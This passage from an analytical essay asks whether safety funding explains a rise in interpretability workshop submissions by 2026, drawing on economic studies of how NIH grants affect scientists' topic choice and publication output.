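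He reported the price for a move of one standard deviation, a unit based on how much these scores usually vary between scientists' past work and their next proposals. This is a small move. In an example from his online appendix, a virologist has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project. A vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses would be one standard deviation beyond that.

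A scientist would need about four times as much funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their current work. An abstract of the 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the increase at $1 million a year, which implies a starting level of about $330,000 a year. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for general readers, Myers (2019) gave a different figure of roughly $4 million for a 30% change in a scientist's research, which is more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

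These amounts are expected funding, the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. Scientists spend the money on research rather than keeping it as a fee for switching topics. Myers thought the extra cost of targeted research might even be fully offset, because the calls attracted more productive scientists.

Whether scientists applied for a grant depended much more on how similar their work was to the call than on the money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Targeted calls therefore mostly attract people who already work on related topics. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, for example, attracted David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov.

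Scientists do change topics for reasons other than grants. Myers cites Bhattacharya and Packalen, who found that biomedical scientists as a group move towards diseases that affect more people and towards topics where progress is becoming easier. Under the research-question explanation, people behaved the same way when language models arrived. Myers also cites Azoulay and colleagues, who found that scientists from neighbouring fields moved into a prominent researcher's field after that researcher died unexpectedly, perhaps because they faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers.

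### What winning a targeted grant changed

The amount of money it takes to get scientists to change topics doesn't show what they do once they have it, so Myers also compared scientists who won grants with those who didn't. Winners tend to have better proposals and might have published more anyway, so the comparison relies on differences in the budgets of NIH institutes. Each review panel judges proposals from the same area of science, but those proposals then compete for the budgets of different institutes. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of winning because one institute has more money that year. Differences in what the applicants later publish are then more likely to come from the grant.

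The grants led winners to publish more than unsuccessful applicants did, and to write papers that were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

If Open Philanthropy's April 2022 awards followed the same pattern, their effect would have been fading around the 2026 workshop deadline, when submissions were rising fastest.

### One more paper for $1.7 million

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) estimates how many papers a standard NIH grant adds. It uses all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000, including unsuccessful ones.

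Reviewers score grant applications to the NIH, which generally funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Jacob and Lefgren used a regression discontinuity design, comparing scientists just above the funding line with those just below it. It would be useful to compare MATS scholars with narrowly rejected applicants for the same reason.

The NIH sometimes funds an application below the funding line, perhaps because officials like the project. Those choices could have distorted a simple comparison of funded and unfunded scientists. Jacob and Lefgren therefore predicted whether an application would win a grant from which side of the line it fell on, and used that prediction to estimate the grant's effect.

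A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one more paper over the next five years, a 7% increase. Each recipient would therefore have published about 14 papers without it.

Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect was small because scientists who were denied an NIH grant had many other sources of funding to try. Suppose that scientists with funding write 15 papers in five years and those without any write five. If eight out of ten rejected applicants find another funder, the rejected group averages 13 papers. Comparing grant winners with rejected applicants then shows a gain of only two papers, although funding adds ten.

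The same problem would affect a study of rejected MATS applicants who joined another fellowship. Without any safety money, interpretability researchers would probably have produced fewer papers than the effects of individual grants suggest, because applicants could not have turned to another safety donor.

### Grants early in a career

Studies of early-career scientists are more relevant to the workshop. In a separate 2011 paper, Jacob and Lefgren used the same approach to study NIH postdoctoral fellowships, which pay for young scientists to train with an established researcher. These fellowships also led to about one additional publication over five years, but this was an increase of about 20% because the fellows published less to begin with.

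A smaller study, however, found no difference in article counts between winners and losers of a grant competition. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* (Saygitov, 2014) followed Russian medical researchers who applied for presidential grants in 2007. Of 149 applicants with a first research degree, 24 won. Saygitov counted their articles for five years before and after the competition. With so few winners, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

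Effects of this size on each person's output could not explain the surge. If every author at the 2026 workshop had received safety support, and it had raised the number of papers they wrote by 20%, then without it the workshop would have received about 670 papers instead of 801, or roughly 130 fewer. With a 7% effect, it would have received about 50 fewer. The number of papers has risen by 658 since 2024.

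If safety money caused much of the rise, it must therefore have worked mainly by bringing people into the field, or by having much larger effects on those already there than these studies found. The growth in the number of first authors fits the first explanation. None of these studies measures how many people money brings into a field, because everyone in them was already a scientist when they applied.

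### Students and career changers

Established biomedical scientists have a lot to lose by switching topics. Myers notes that single pieces of their equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and that their specialised knowledge and preferences also discourage them from switching. A student who has not yet chosen a thesis topic has much less to give up. A career changer may give up a good salary but has no laboratory to re-equip. The median interpretability grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was $40,000, 1% of the $4 million in Myers's estimate, but it could pay for a newcomer to spend six months on the subject. These differences are a reason to expect safety funding to change more people's research topics than NIH funding would.

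But people who would switch topics for a small grant might also switch because of an exciting paper, a new language model or an enthusiastic supervisor. Over a third of the MATS scholars who answered a survey expected that they would have been doing alignment research even without the programme. If switching is easy, safety money and the research questions themselves both become more plausible explanations for why hundreds of people moved into interpretability.

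Newcomers also have fewer other sources of funding if a safety funder rejects them. A professor can apply to the National Science Foundation or put a student on a university stipend, while a former software engineer without a doctorate usually cannot. Winning a grant should therefore make a larger difference for such newcomers than Jacob and Lefgren found for NIH applicants. Doctoral students are closer to the NIH applicants, since their university may pay them whichever topic they choose.

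### Cheap experiments and short papers

Research on small models is cheap. The $1.7 million cost of a typical NIH grant would cover 42 stipends of $40,000. If each stipend led to one additional workshop paper, the cost per paper would be about 2% of Jacob and Lefgren's figure. Even if only one in five did, the money would add eight papers, compared with one from the NIH grant. Funding should therefore produce more additional papers per dollar in interpretability than in biomedicine.

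Low costs also mean fewer people need a grant. Someone with a laptop and a free model can do a small interpretability project unpaid, while a biologist without funding may be unable to run an experiment.

The effect on submissions looks larger still because the workshop takes short papers. NIH grants support long projects, and Jacob and Lefgren counted publications, whereas the surge is in submissions, including rejected ones. A six-month stipend can lead to a four-page paper well before it leads to a journal article.

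Economists have long had doubts about measuring productivity by counting papers. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) quotes an older description of the scientific paper as "an elastic yardstick of scientific achievement". It proposes estimating researchers' productivity from how much they say they would pay for the things they need to do their work. It also cites Myers's finding that researchers face large costs when they change direction.

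### Popular topics and lasting effects

The NIH often uses targeted calls for topics that scientists neglect. Its staff told Myers that they wanted to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, though requests from Congress also influenced the topics. It probably costs more to attract scientists to neglected subjects than to popular ones. Interpretability was the most popular subject among MATS applicants in 2024, so donors should have needed to offer much less to attract people to it. But more of those people would also have chosen it without the money, so donors could have paid for many papers while causing few of them.

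The effects of safety funding may last longer than the four to five years that Myers observed. An NIH winner can return to an established line of research when the grant ends, but a student whose first project was on interpretability has no earlier specialism to return to. After a few years, the student would also find it harder to change fields, and so could stay in interpretability long after a stipend had run out. If so, grants and training from 2022 or 2023 could still have been adding papers in 2026, and a fall in funding might take years to reduce the number of submissions.

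Comparisons between grant winners and rejected applicants also miss any benefit that the two groups share. If a winner writes free software or a good tutorial, the rejected applicants can use it too. If a tool doubled everyone's output, the comparison would show no effect from the grant that paid for it. This matters more in interpretability than in fields where each laboratory needs its own expensive equipment, because newcomers can download most of what they need.
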